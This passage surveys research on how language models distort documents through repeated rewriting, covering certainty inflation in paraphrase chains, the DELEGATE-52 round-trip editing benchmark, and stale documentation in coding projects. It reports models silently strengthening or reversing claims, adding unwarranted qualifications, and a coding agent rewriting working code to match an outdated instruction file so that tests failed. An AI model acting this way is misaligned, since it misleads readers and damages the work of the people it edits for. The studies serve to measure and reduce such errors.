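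Larger models reduced distortion unevenly. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7% of the science sentences it rewrote as news, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but it distorted only slightly less than Haiku when paraphrasing X-ray sentences (27.4% against 29.1%). The largest GPT model tested, gpt-5.4, distorted slightly more of the news sentences than the smallest, although fewer of its shifts were upwards.

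### Five paraphrases in a row

To test whether the shifts build up, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. In the science sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, and the rates hardly moved after that. In the X-ray sentences, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of strengthened sentences grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth paraphrases, while the share that lost certainty stayed roughly flat.

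If each paraphrase had strengthened 20% of the sentences not yet strengthened, 67% would have gained certainty after five rounds (1 − 0.8⁵). The actual figure was 40%, so the process slowed but did not stop, and five rounds are too few to show where it would end. For the two models whose individual X-ray sentences the researchers traced, a strengthened sentence rarely became cautious again, whereas a weakened one more often later became stronger than the original.

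The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty as the science sentences (4.84 per 100 words against 1.54), so there was more cautious wording left to remove after the first round. The researchers had also picked half of the X-ray sentences for sounding uncertain, so 40% is too high an estimate for an ordinary report. By the same reasoning, rewriting can add little certainty to a table of product dimensions but a lot to a troubleshooting page, where nearly every sentence names a possible fault.

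### Tone in translated news and published writing

*The Broken Telephone Changes Tone*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tracked how the wording of 600 BBC news articles changed over 12 rounds of translation into another language and back. Its 17 experiments varied the languages, the models and the arrangement of the chain. Hedges became rarer. Evidential markers, which indicate how somebody knows something, became more common, as did factive words such as "reveal", which presuppose that a claim is true. In an invented example, "officials said the bridge might close" could become "officials revealed that the bridge would close".

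Active verbs also became less frequent, and passives that name the doer with "by" disappeared faster than other passives. Nouns made from verbs, such as "closure" from "close", became more common, and formal degree adverbs replaced informal ones. These changes can remove the person responsible from a sentence. If "engineers disabled the alarm" becomes "the disabling of the alarm", readers of an incident report can no longer tell who disabled it. Counts of words and constructions support the direction of the X-ray results but not their size, because they can't show how often a particular claim became stronger.

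Hedges have also become rarer in machine-learning abstracts since the release of ChatGPT. *SciZoom* (2026) compared the abstracts of nearly 45,000 papers from before and after the release. Hedging words fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed at about 9.3. The paper argues that if scientific norms had changed, assertive words would have increased too. But authors could have hedged less without becoming more assertive. The comparison also doesn't separate model-edited abstracts from the rest, so although model editing would be expected to cause such a drop, the result doesn't prove that it did.

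Clinicians who correct model drafts, by contrast, tend to add hedging. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced passages in model-drafted notes introduced hedging in 4,803 passages that had none and removed it entirely from 3,135. The drafts may have been too confident, or the clinicians may have added doubts that hadn't come up in the consultation.

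### When the argument changes

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model revisions of the same essays. Eighty-six university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars in 2021 and revised it after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The models' instructions ranged from expanding the essay to making only the minimal necessary edits or correcting only the grammar.

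The researchers turned each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and measured how each revision moved it. The students' revisions made small shifts in many directions, while the models' made larger shifts, nearly all in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays. Even the minimal and grammar-only instructions produced large shifts. Under the minimal instruction, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any class of word by less than 5%.

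Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so a large shift in an essay's embedding doesn't prove that its argument changed. The evidence for changed arguments comes from examples. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the sentence no longer makes sense. In another essay, gpt-5-mini reduced a list of four objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect. It had been asked to improve the essay generally, which allows more cutting than correcting grammar does, but a reader of the new version can't learn what the objections were.

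The students' small revisions are not necessarily the right standard. Some students may have changed less than the comments called for because rewriting takes effort. The comments could also ask for better claims or evidence, which conflicts with an instruction to make minimal edits. However, it is unlikely that any comment asked for the reversal in the grammar example.

Abdulhai and colleagues studied single revisions, but the common direction of those revisions matters for long chains. If each of n revisions moved a text one step in an independent random direction, the text would typically end up √n steps from where it started, or 5 steps after 25 revisions, because many of the moves would partly cancel. If all the revisions went the same way, it would end up n steps away, or 25. A real text would probably move less than that, since revisions often become smaller as a text approaches the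 style the model tends to produce, but when revisions share a direction, a later one is unlikely to undo an earlier one by accident.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a model. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, so the model may not have caused all of the difference.

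### When models add doubt

Some models make claims too cautious when they revise a text. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs to hold up under peer review. The paragraphs came from computer-science papers written before ChatGPT. OpenAI's recent models added qualifications that the paragraph gave no basis for, such as saying that the gains "do not by themselves establish" something. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6-astra wrote 1.30 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Across all the paragraphs, it softened 38% of the original claims and retracted 8%. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost no such qualifications.

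The number of qualifications GPT-6-astra added depended mostly on the prompt. When asked only to polish the text, it added almost none, even over three successive rounds. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of reviewers, it added about 80% as many as under the peer-review prompt. Polishing may still have changed how confident the text sounded, because the count included only added qualifications and would miss a deleted "may".

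Some of the new caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared GPT-6-astra's changes with the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected overstated claims. Most of the added qualifications they checked were of no use to a careful reader. The model had only the paragraph, so an editor would need the rest of the paper to tell the corrections from the unnecessary qualifications. The same problem would arise if someone asked a model to make the backup specification more accurate without giving it the March test report. The model might well add a caveat, but it would need luck to add the right one, which is that some restores above 10 GB had failed.

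Models that review text could reinforce a habit of adding qualifications or of removing them. Liao and colleagues took papers that had been rewritten to answer a reviewer's concerns and removed only the qualifications added in the rewrite. AI reviewers then gave the papers lower scores. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three reviewing models gave confidently written papers lower scores after the researchers added hedging words. Both results can hold, because a specific-sounding limitation may read as rigour and repeated use of "possibly" as weakness.

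### Does certainty rise or settle in the middle?

The sweetener texts in *Lost Before Translation* converged on moderate confidence, which seems to conflict with the general rise in certainty reported in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. The choice of starting texts explains part of the difference. If three texts started below that moderate level for every one above it, three quarters would gain certainty, and a study that reported only the overall balance would find an upward bias. The most assertive sweetener text called its claim a "mathematical fact", which scientific papers and X-ray reports seldom do, so certainty in such documents has more room to rise than to fall.

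The single rewrites also moved certainty in both directions. All the models except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most cautious science sentences and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. The two groups were the same size, so a surplus of cautious sentences doesn't explain why increases were more common. Claude Haiku and Gemini also raised the certainty of about 20% of the most confident sentences, which a simple shift towards moderate certainty would not explain.

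Differences in task and model account for some of the rest. GPT-6-astra behaved differently when polishing a text than when preparing it for review, and Llama 3.3 tended to make X-ray sentences more cautious while most other models tended to make them less cautious. The measures also differ, since one scores a whole text from 0 to 10 and the other compares two versions of a sentence. Researchers could separate these influences by giving the sweetener texts to several models with both prompts and scoring the results both ways.

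### Whether a low temperature helps

A temperature near zero kept facts stable in the French translation chains of *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. But in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) increased certainty distortion in the science sentences by 9% to 20%, depending on the model. Most of the extra shifts were towards greater certainty.

The two results are compatible if randomness and a model's most likely word choices cause different errors. At a high temperature, a model sometimes picks an unusual word that changes a fact, and a low temperature prevents this. But suppose a model paraphrasing a certain kind of hedged claim gives "is" a probability of 60% and "may be" 40%. It would strengthen about six in ten such claims at a temperature of 1, and all of them with greedy decoding.

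Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models that are now old. They called a conclusion generalised if it described a whole category without a word such as "many", used the present tense, or recommended an action. The backup specification met the second criterion when "restores usually finished" in the March test became "restores usually finish". The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, so a low temperature reduced a form of overclaiming here, which fits less well with the previous two results.

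Broader scope differs from greater certainty, because "restores may finish within 30 minutes" is both general and hedged. The models and the task also differed, and only 400 of the summaries used a temperature of 0. None of the three studies measured facts, scope and certainty in the same rewrites at different temperatures, so the explanation based on randomness and habit is plausible but untested. For now, a low temperature is a reasonable choice for preserving facts, but it might not preserve hedges such as "may".

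### Asking a model to preserve certainty

A general request for accuracy can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled. In summaries of 100 medical abstracts, the number of generalised conclusions rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* tested a more specific request on the science sentences by adding three instructions to the prompt one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions reduced distortion, but the rewrites still increased certainty more often than they decreased it. Adding the third made increases and decreases nearly equal.

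That balance is of limited use in a reference document. Of the paraphrased sentences, 19.4% still gained certainty and about 21% lost it. If one warning in a manual becomes too strong and another too weak, the average confidence is right but both warnings are wrong. Some of the remaining distortion is probably noise from the judge. The clearest accumulation occurred in the X-ray sentences, but the researchers tested these instructions only on science sentences, so the results don't show whether asking for preserved certainty would have slowed the rise from 20% to 40%.

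## How much do documents degrade over a long series of editing tasks?

In April 2026, Laban and two colleagues at Microsoft released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that tests models on long series of edits. Unlike most retelling chains, its tests change the instruction from step to step. The name refers to delegating edits to a model without checking each one, and to the 52 kinds of document in the test, which include recipes, accounting ledgers, chess games and Python code.

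Grading an edit normally requires someone to write a correct version for comparison. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by following every edit with its inverse. A perfect model would reproduce the original document after this round trip, so the result can be graded against the original.

### One round trip, step by step

One of the tasks uses an accounting ledger, which lists an organisation's payments.

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
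2. It writes the new files, and the session ends.
3. A new session begins. The model receives the files and an instruction to merge them into a single ledger in date order. It has no access to the original ledger or the earlier instruction.
4. A program compares the merged ledger with the original and calculates a reconstruction score from 0 to 100%.

If the ledger has 200 entries and the model overlooks three of them in step 2, step 3 cannot restore them. If the model copies a payment of $1,250 as $1,520, the merge will carry the wrong amount into the new ledger.

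The model is never told that a later edit will reverse the change, so it can't prepare for it. Some edits would destroy information needed to reverse them. For example, rearranging the sections of a report loses their original order. In such cases, the model is also told to save that information in a separate file.

The next round trip uses a different task and starts from whatever document the last one produced. If M is the model, s₀ the original, fᵢ the instruction for the i-th edit and bᵢ the instruction for its inverse, then

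tᵢ = M(sᵢ₋₁, fᵢ)

sᵢ = M(tᵢ, bᵢ)

score after i round trips = similarity(s₀, sᵢ)

The model sees only the latest version, but scoring always compares that version with the original. The test is therefore a transmission chain with a known correct answer at the end of every round trip. The main experiment ran for ten round trips, or 20 edits. Each document had between five and ten tasks, and the model did all of them in random order before repeating any.

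The benchmark has 310 real documents and 2,125 tasks. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so a long one would fill several printed pages. Each comes with distractors, files on a related topic that the model doesn't need for the task.

### How the program scores a document

For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a parser, a program that breaks a file into meaningful parts, such as the ingredients, quantities and steps of a recipe. The score depends on how well those parts match between the two texts being compared. They used this method because a character-by-character comparison would penalise a harmless blank line and barely penalise a wrong digit. To check each scoring program, they deleted pieces of a document and required the score to fall at least in proportion, so a document that had lost 5 of its 20 blocks could not score above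 75%.

Simpler measures were poor substitutes for the parsers' scores. When GPT 5.4 rated how closely pairs of documents matched in meaning, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with those scores. The correlation fell to 0.47 among pairs of similar length, where a missing chunk of text no longer made the difference obvious. Model judges and embedding comparisons tended to give high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. An editor who asks a model whether a new version still matches the old one may be wrongly reassured in the same way.

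A model could also get a perfect score by ignoring both instructions and returning the document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits. The models attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of the edits, and only part of it in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

### Scores in April 2026

After 20 edits, the three leading models in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had lost an average of 25% of the documents' content. The other 16 models did worse. Scores had been improving quickly, for example among OpenAI's models.

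| Model | Date of version | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4o | November 2024 | 14.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT 4.1 | April 2025 | 49.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT 5.1 | November 2025 | 60.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT 5.2 | December 2025 | 66.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | March 2026 | 71.5% | 55.2% |

OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-astra, so these scores only describe the models of early 2026. Between GPT 4.1 and GPT 5.4, the loss fell from 50.5% to 28.5% in about 11 months, a rate of halving every 13 months. At that pace, a model released in December 2026 would still lose about 18%. This is a rough projection from one company's models, and progress could easily be faster. Laban and colleagues suggest that developers train models on the tasks, which would raise scores on these round trips and perhaps improve editing more generally.

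Python code was an exception to the losses. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a clarification that the same three researchers posted on 15 May, puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits across all kinds of document, but at less than 1% for Python. A file can therefore pass through a model 20 times with little damage. One likely reason is that a developer can train a model on code by running the code to see whether it works, while a wiki page has no equivalent test.

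The differences between other kinds of document are smaller. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, scores averaged 97.3% for science and engineering files and 89.9% for everyday documents such as calendars. Scores tended to be higher for repetitive documents and lower for those with more ordinary prose, though both effects were only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Manuals and encyclopedia pages are mostly prose, so they may degrade somewhat more, but this evidence comes from one model and one round trip per test.

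Tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging or sorting items into classes, scored slightly lower than tasks that manipulate short pieces of text. Scores averaged 94.0% for tasks that required one kind of operation and 82.6% for those that required five. Asking a model to translate, regroup and renumber a page in one go is therefore riskier than asking it only to renumber the page.

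The researchers also tested nine image models on six photographs, with edits such as giving trees autumn colours and then making them green again. After 20 edits, the best models scored only about 30%. This test is less fair than the text tests, because a model given only the autumn picture can't determine the trees' original shade of green.

### Why the loss was smaller than simple compounding predicts

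GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip. If every round trip kept 94.3% of what was left, the compounding formula would give a score after ten of

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

or 56%. The measured score was 71.5%.

| Round trips | Edits | Prediction from compounding | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 10 | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 20 | 55.6% | 71.5% |

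The prediction works well for the first few round trips and then becomes too pessimistic. The average score fell by nearly six points in the first round trip and by less than one in the last.

This can happen even if the model never improves at any task. Suppose, for example, that each ledger has five tasks. The model handles four of them perfectly but ruins 30% of the ledger the first time it attempts the fifth. After one round trip, the model has attempted the hard task on one ledger in five, so the average score is 94%. After five round trips, it has attempted the task on every ledger, and the average is 70%. If repeating the task does no further damage, the average stays at 70%, whereas compounding 94% over ten round trips would predict 54%.

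Differences between documents have a similar effect. If half the documents never lost anything and the other half kept 88.6% at each round trip, the average would be 94.3% after one round trip. After ten it would be 65%, because half the documents would still be intact.

An experiment with four models supports the first explanation. In some runs the model rotated through the different tasks as usual, and in others it repeated a single round trip ten times. After one round trip the two arrangements gave nearly the same scores. After ten, GPT 5.4 scored 66.9% with rotation and 87.1% with repetition. The gap for the other models was between 18 and 23 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the variety of tasks causes most of the loss. In the invented example, rotation does more harm because every ledger goes through the hard task, while four fifths of the repeated runs never include it. Repetition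 may also do less harm because the first pass leaves the document in a form that the same task no longer changes, much as the conference abstracts stopped changing after a few revisions.

In a separate experiment, the researchers extended the runs to 100 edits by cycling through the same tasks, and the documents kept degrading. GPT 5.4 scored 72.9% after 20 edits, 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% after 100. GPT 4.1 ended at 33.3%. GPT 5.4's decline slowed to about 0.3 points per round trip over the last 50 edits, but none of the four models leveled off, and they made new errors on tasks they had already done.

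The comparison with compounding therefore rules out a constant average loss of 5.7% per round trip for GPT 5.4, but it does not show that documents become safer to edit as they get older. If the loss slowed largely because tasks began to repeat, a page that keeps receiving new kinds of requests may continue to lose content at closer to the early rate. The researchers expect that their scores would have been lower if no task had repeated.

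### A few large failures cause most of the loss

Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a single round trip that lowers the reconstruction score by at least 10 points. These failures accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss, 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, and 97% for the weakest model.

With GPT 5.4, about 55% of runs had at least one critical failure over 20 edits. Those runs lost an average of about 48 points to critical failures, or about half of their score. This figure is the average loss from critical failures across all runs divided by the share of runs that had one.

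Smaller drops added up to between 3 and 8 points per run for every one of the 19 models. The total from critical failures ranged from 19 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to more than 90 for the weakest model. The strongest models therefore did better mainly because they had fewer disasters and had them later. (The comparison is slightly unfair to them, since a document that a weak model has already wrecked has little left to lose in small steps.)

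A short trial does little to predict the risk of critical failure over a long series of edits. After one round trip, GPT 5 had caused a critical failure in 14.9% of runs, slightly fewer than GPT 5.2 at 15.8%. After ten round trips, the rate was 71.5% for GPT 5 and 60.7% for GPT 5.2.

A large drop in score doesn't always mean that a large amount of text looks different. If a model misread the date format of a ledger and swapped day and month throughout, one misunderstanding would damage every entry while leaving the file the same length. The researchers separated deletion from corruption with a simple calculation. With n₀ elements in the original, n in the reconstructed version and a score of s, they calculated

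coverage = the smaller of n / n₀ and 1

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − s

If 180 of a ledger's 200 entries remain after editing, coverage is 90%. If the score is 70%, deletion accounts for 10 points of the 30-point loss and corruption for the other 20.

By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The calculation covers the 38 kinds of document for which counting elements makes sense. If a model drops ten entries and invents ten others, the count stays the same, so the calculation classifies all the damage as corruption.

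The contrast between models was much weaker in a separate analysis that labelled individual failures by type. Deletion made up 28% of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o. The two results are consistent if weaker models delete content only somewhat more often but lose far more each time, for instance by stopping halfway through a file.

### Longer documents, irrelevant files and tools

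To test the effect of length, the researchers took one document of about 10,000 tokens from each of five kinds, including ledgers, calendars and playlists, and removed entries to make shorter versions. GPT 5.4 then made the same edits to every version, without distractors.

| Document size | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
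| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 83.1% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 72.2% | 59.9% |

The percentages fall with length, so the model was more likely to spoil each entry in a long document than in a short one. If it were equally likely to spoil an entry at any length, the percentages would be about equal, because a longer ledger would have more errors but also more entries.

Each additional 1,000 tokens of document length lowered scores by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Laban and colleagues call this a snowball effect. The gap keeps widening, but only about fivefold over ten round trips, so length adds less damage per round trip later than at the start. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only five kinds of document. Still, the pattern of longer documents degrading more is clear enough to be a reason not to ask a model to reorganise an entire manual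 at once.

Irrelevant files caused similarly gradual damage. After two edits, GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% with irrelevant files present and 94.7% without them. After 20 edits, the scores were 71.5% and 77.8%. All four models in this comparison ended with higher scores when they received only the files they needed. Many editing systems search for related pages and give them to the model as background. If the search returns irrelevant pages, a test of one edit would miss most of the harm.

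More surprisingly, the models scored lower when they had tools. In the main experiment, the model received all the files in its prompt and wrote out the complete result. In another version, it worked as an agent that chose its own steps and could read, write and delete files or run Python code. Working as an agent lowered the score after 20 edits from 71.5% to 68.3% for GPT 5.4, from 66.1% to 63.4% for GPT 5.2, from 60.5% to 52.1% for GPT 5.1 and from 49.5% to 40.4% for GPT 4.1. Scores fell even though the agents saw only file names until they opened a file, and so could avoid most of the distractors.

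Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was suspicious of this result and argued on Hacker News that tools for reading and writing whole files are "just round-tripping with an extra step". The objection is partly right. The agents had no tool for replacing a single passage, so they had to either write a program to make the change or output the whole file again. GPT 5.4 used only code for 45% of its edits and only file writing for 49%, while GPT 4.1 used only code for 10%.

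Editing with code can also damage a document, because a program with a mistake in its sorting rule will misplace every entry the rule covers. The published averages combine edits made with code and edits made by rewriting files, so we can't tell from them how much of the damage came from each. The result is good evidence that basic file tools don't solve the problem, but it is little evidence about the editing tools in commercial coding assistants or about patches, which name only the lines to change.

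### Where the test is too harsh and where it is too lenient

In their May clarification, the researchers describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long editing with little human checking, not a measure of a model's overall ability, task success or user satisfaction. They also say that their simple set of tools does not represent products built for particular kinds of work, and that current products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised software. This is plausible, but Microsoft Research gives no measurements of how much those products help, and Microsoft sells some of them.

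The test's edits are probably too drastic to represent ordinary maintenance of a reference document. Most wiki editors change a sentence or add a paragraph. Few split a page into categories and merge it again, let alone do ten such reorganisations in a row. A loss of 28.5% after 20 large transformations therefore doesn't imply a similar loss after 20 small corrections. Also, nobody reviewed the documents between edits, so an error that a reviewer might have caught at once stayed in for the rest of the run.

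The test is too lenient in other respects. Each task must have an exact inverse, which rules out requests to shorten a page, improve its style or adapt it for beginners. In the earlier experiments, such requests led models to change "may" to "is" and remove minority views. A parser that matches ingredients or payments also can't detect a small change of tone. So although DELEGATE-52 is strong evidence about damage to the content of structured files, it is weak evidence about certainty distortion.

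A round trip can also hide an error. Suppose the model files a train ticket under office supplies when it splits the ledger. When it merges the files by date, the ticket returns to its original place and the score is perfect. Anyone who used the split files would still have had the wrong totals. A low score also doesn't show which of the two edits went wrong. If both were equally damaging, GPT 5.4's first-round score of 94.3% would mean that each edit kept about 97%, but the inverse might well be harder or easier than the original edit.

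A document that should return to its starting point is an odd model of a living page, whose facts are supposed to change. The benchmark measures whether a model preserves existing content, but not whether it makes every update it should.

### Later benchmarks of document editing

*EditPropBench* (May 2026) tests that missing ability on scientific manuscripts by giving a model a correction to one fact and asking it to revise the other claims that depend on it. In the backup specification, for example, a new test might show that restores take 90 minutes instead of 30. An editor would have to change that number and also the sentence that promises a restore during a lunch break, which doesn't contain the number. In the hard cases, where the dependence is implicit or the claim is freely worded, the best of five systems missed about 30% of the claims that needed changing. Language models still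 did better overall than programs that only substitute one value for another.

These errors come from changing too little, whereas DELEGATE-52 mostly catches unwanted changes. They can also cause later drift, since an editor who notices a contradiction may change the sentence that was right. *EditPropBench* measures only a single correction, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

*DocOps* (July 2026), a benchmark of 210 tasks, tests whether agents can edit files in their original formats while preserving the rest of the file. Performance fell substantially on tasks that required agents to track many steps, handle dependencies between them and maintain the file's structure. Agents repeatedly lost track of the document's overall state or failed to verify that they had done what the task required. This is consistent with the losses in DELEGATE-52, but DocOps tests single long assignments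 rather than a series of separate revisions. An agent can in principle return to the original file during an assignment, whereas each new editor in a series has only the version the previous one left.

*The Last Mile Is the File*, published in September, focuses on office documents and reports both a score and a strict pass or fail. On several of the easy tasks, the coding agent Codex scored 90 out of 100 but failed the strict check. In a contract or specification, errors that lower the score by only 10 points may still affect a clause that somebody relies on.

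*The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) leaves chains of edits to future work, but proposes reporting results separately for a model that starts each edit from a correct file and one that starts from the output of the previous edit. A higher failure rate in the second case would mean that damaged documents cause further damage, while equal rates would mean that errors accumulate without making later edits harder. Results from DELEGATE-52 hint that existing damage does cause more. In its lowest-scoring round trips, about 8% of edits had become impossible because earlier errors had removed or garbled the content that the instruction referred to.

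## What happens when models maintain software documentation and specifications?

Software documentation includes manuals, specifications, code comments and the README file that introduces a project. It has an advantage over most of the documents in those tests, because a reader can compare it with the program it describes. If a manual lists a command that no longer exists, anyone who tries the command will find out.

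Like other reference documents, documentation can either go stale or pick up errors when somebody revises it. (Software researchers often call staleness "documentation drift", even though the text itself hasn't changed.)

Comparing a specification with the program doesn't always show which one to fix. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification that has a login session expire after 30 minutes, while the program ends it after 60. The model that wrote the code may have ignored the specification, in which case the code is wrong, or the team may have later decided on 60 minutes and not updated the specification. An automatic check finds the same mismatch in both cases.

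### How a bug can become a requirement

Suppose a team resolves such mismatches by having a model update the documentation to match the code. In the invented example below, a backup service has a timeout, the time it waits for an answer before giving up, of 30 seconds because some servers take 20 seconds to wake up.

| Step | What happens | Specification | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A developer chooses the timeout | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
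| 1 | A model switches to a library that counts in milliseconds and enters 3,000 instead of 30,000 | 30 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 2 | A model updates the specification to match the code | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 3 | A model writes a test from the specification | 3 seconds | 3 seconds, with a test |
| 4 | After complaints about failed backups, a developer sets 30 seconds; the test fails, and a model restores the old value | 3 seconds | 3 seconds, with a test |

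After step 1, comparing the specification with the code would have exposed the bug. Step 2 removes the mismatch but not the bug. The specification, code and test then all support the wrong value, so a source check that treats the code as the evidence will pass. The real evidence for 30 seconds is the servers' wake-up time, which nobody wrote down.

Researchers have tested each half of this loop separately. For the step from code to description, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) asked a model whether statements about what a program should output were correct. The model rejected correct statements more often when the code had a bug. In one case it explained that a method was "expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the faulty code. A later study, cited in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), found that tests detected about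 14% of faults instead of 25% when a model wrote them from faulty code.

Newer reasoning models can do better. *Seeking Specifications* (Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson, 2025) used 50 C programs to test whether DeepSeek-R1 would specify what buggy code did or what its author had intended. The model almost always noticed the bugs and described the intended behaviour. However, many of the programs were textbook exercises such as binary search, and a model can tell that a binary search is faulty because it has seen many correct ones. If the code sets a 3-second timeout for a service that needs 30, the model may not notice the mistake, because 3 seconds is an ordinary timeout and nothing in the code shows that the service needs longer.

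The same limit applies to a remedy in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026). A model is warned that the code may be buggy and describes what the code is meant to do, then writes tests from that description without seeing the code. This should help when the purpose is recognisable from the code, but do little otherwise.

Describing code in plain language can also reveal a bug. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026), the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough for 86% to 91% of the bugs that a reader could recognise from such a description. Somebody who knows the servers might spot "the client gives up after 3 seconds", so step 2 could end the loop if the right person reviewed it. That seems less likely given Agarwal and colleagues' interviews, in which most people who used specification tools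 read specifications only in part or left the review to other models.

### When the code follows the document

Xu and Wu (2026) studied how documentation affects the code that agents write in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file, which a coding agent loads at the start of every session and which is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file specified one convention, such as printing messages to the screen, while all the existing code used another, such as writing them to a log. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project.

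The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' tendency to follow the file to models receiving it as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of them.

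Adding a one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency, largely reversed the result. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices and rewrote none of it.

When the file and the code disagreed in these projects, the file was always the outdated one. In the timeout example, the code is wrong after step 1, so an agent obeying the same sentence would follow the bug. The half of the sentence that asks agents to report inconsistencies is more useful in that case, because a person can see the disagreement before anyone removes it. With the sentence in place, both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

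None of these experiments ran the two halves in sequence, so how often a bug completes the loop is unknown.

### How often documentation falls behind

Documentation was often outdated before models wrote any of it. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023) report in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* that more than a quarter of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had at least one outdated reference in their documentation. The method, described in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022), looks for names that were in both the text and the code when somebody last updated the text but have since disappeared from the code. It would miss a wrong timeout value, because the setting's name is still in the code.

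*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) applied this kind of check to instruction files and flagged potentially stale references in 23% of 356 projects. Such counts can include many false alarms. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in instruction files, and their software could not find 5.3% of them. They inspected a sample of the missing paths by hand and found that only 42% were real errors. The others were mostly placeholders, examples or paths outside the project. They estimated the true error rate at 2.2%, compared with 3.5% for README files in the same projects.

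Slightly more than half of the real errors had been there from the start. Some paths belonged to a planned layout that nobody built, and a few seem to have been invented. Models showed no sign of making these errors more often than people. In files whose first version carried a trace of a coding agent, 4.9% of paths were missing, compared with 5.5% in the rest, though these figures include the false alarms and don't show who wrote the later lines.

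About 1% of the paths that were correct at first went stale each month. Projects fixed 61% of the stale paths, mostly in the same commit (a saved set of changes) that moved the file. The unfixed errors had been there for a median of 59 days. Apparently, people and agents correct the documentation while changing the code but seldom come back to it.

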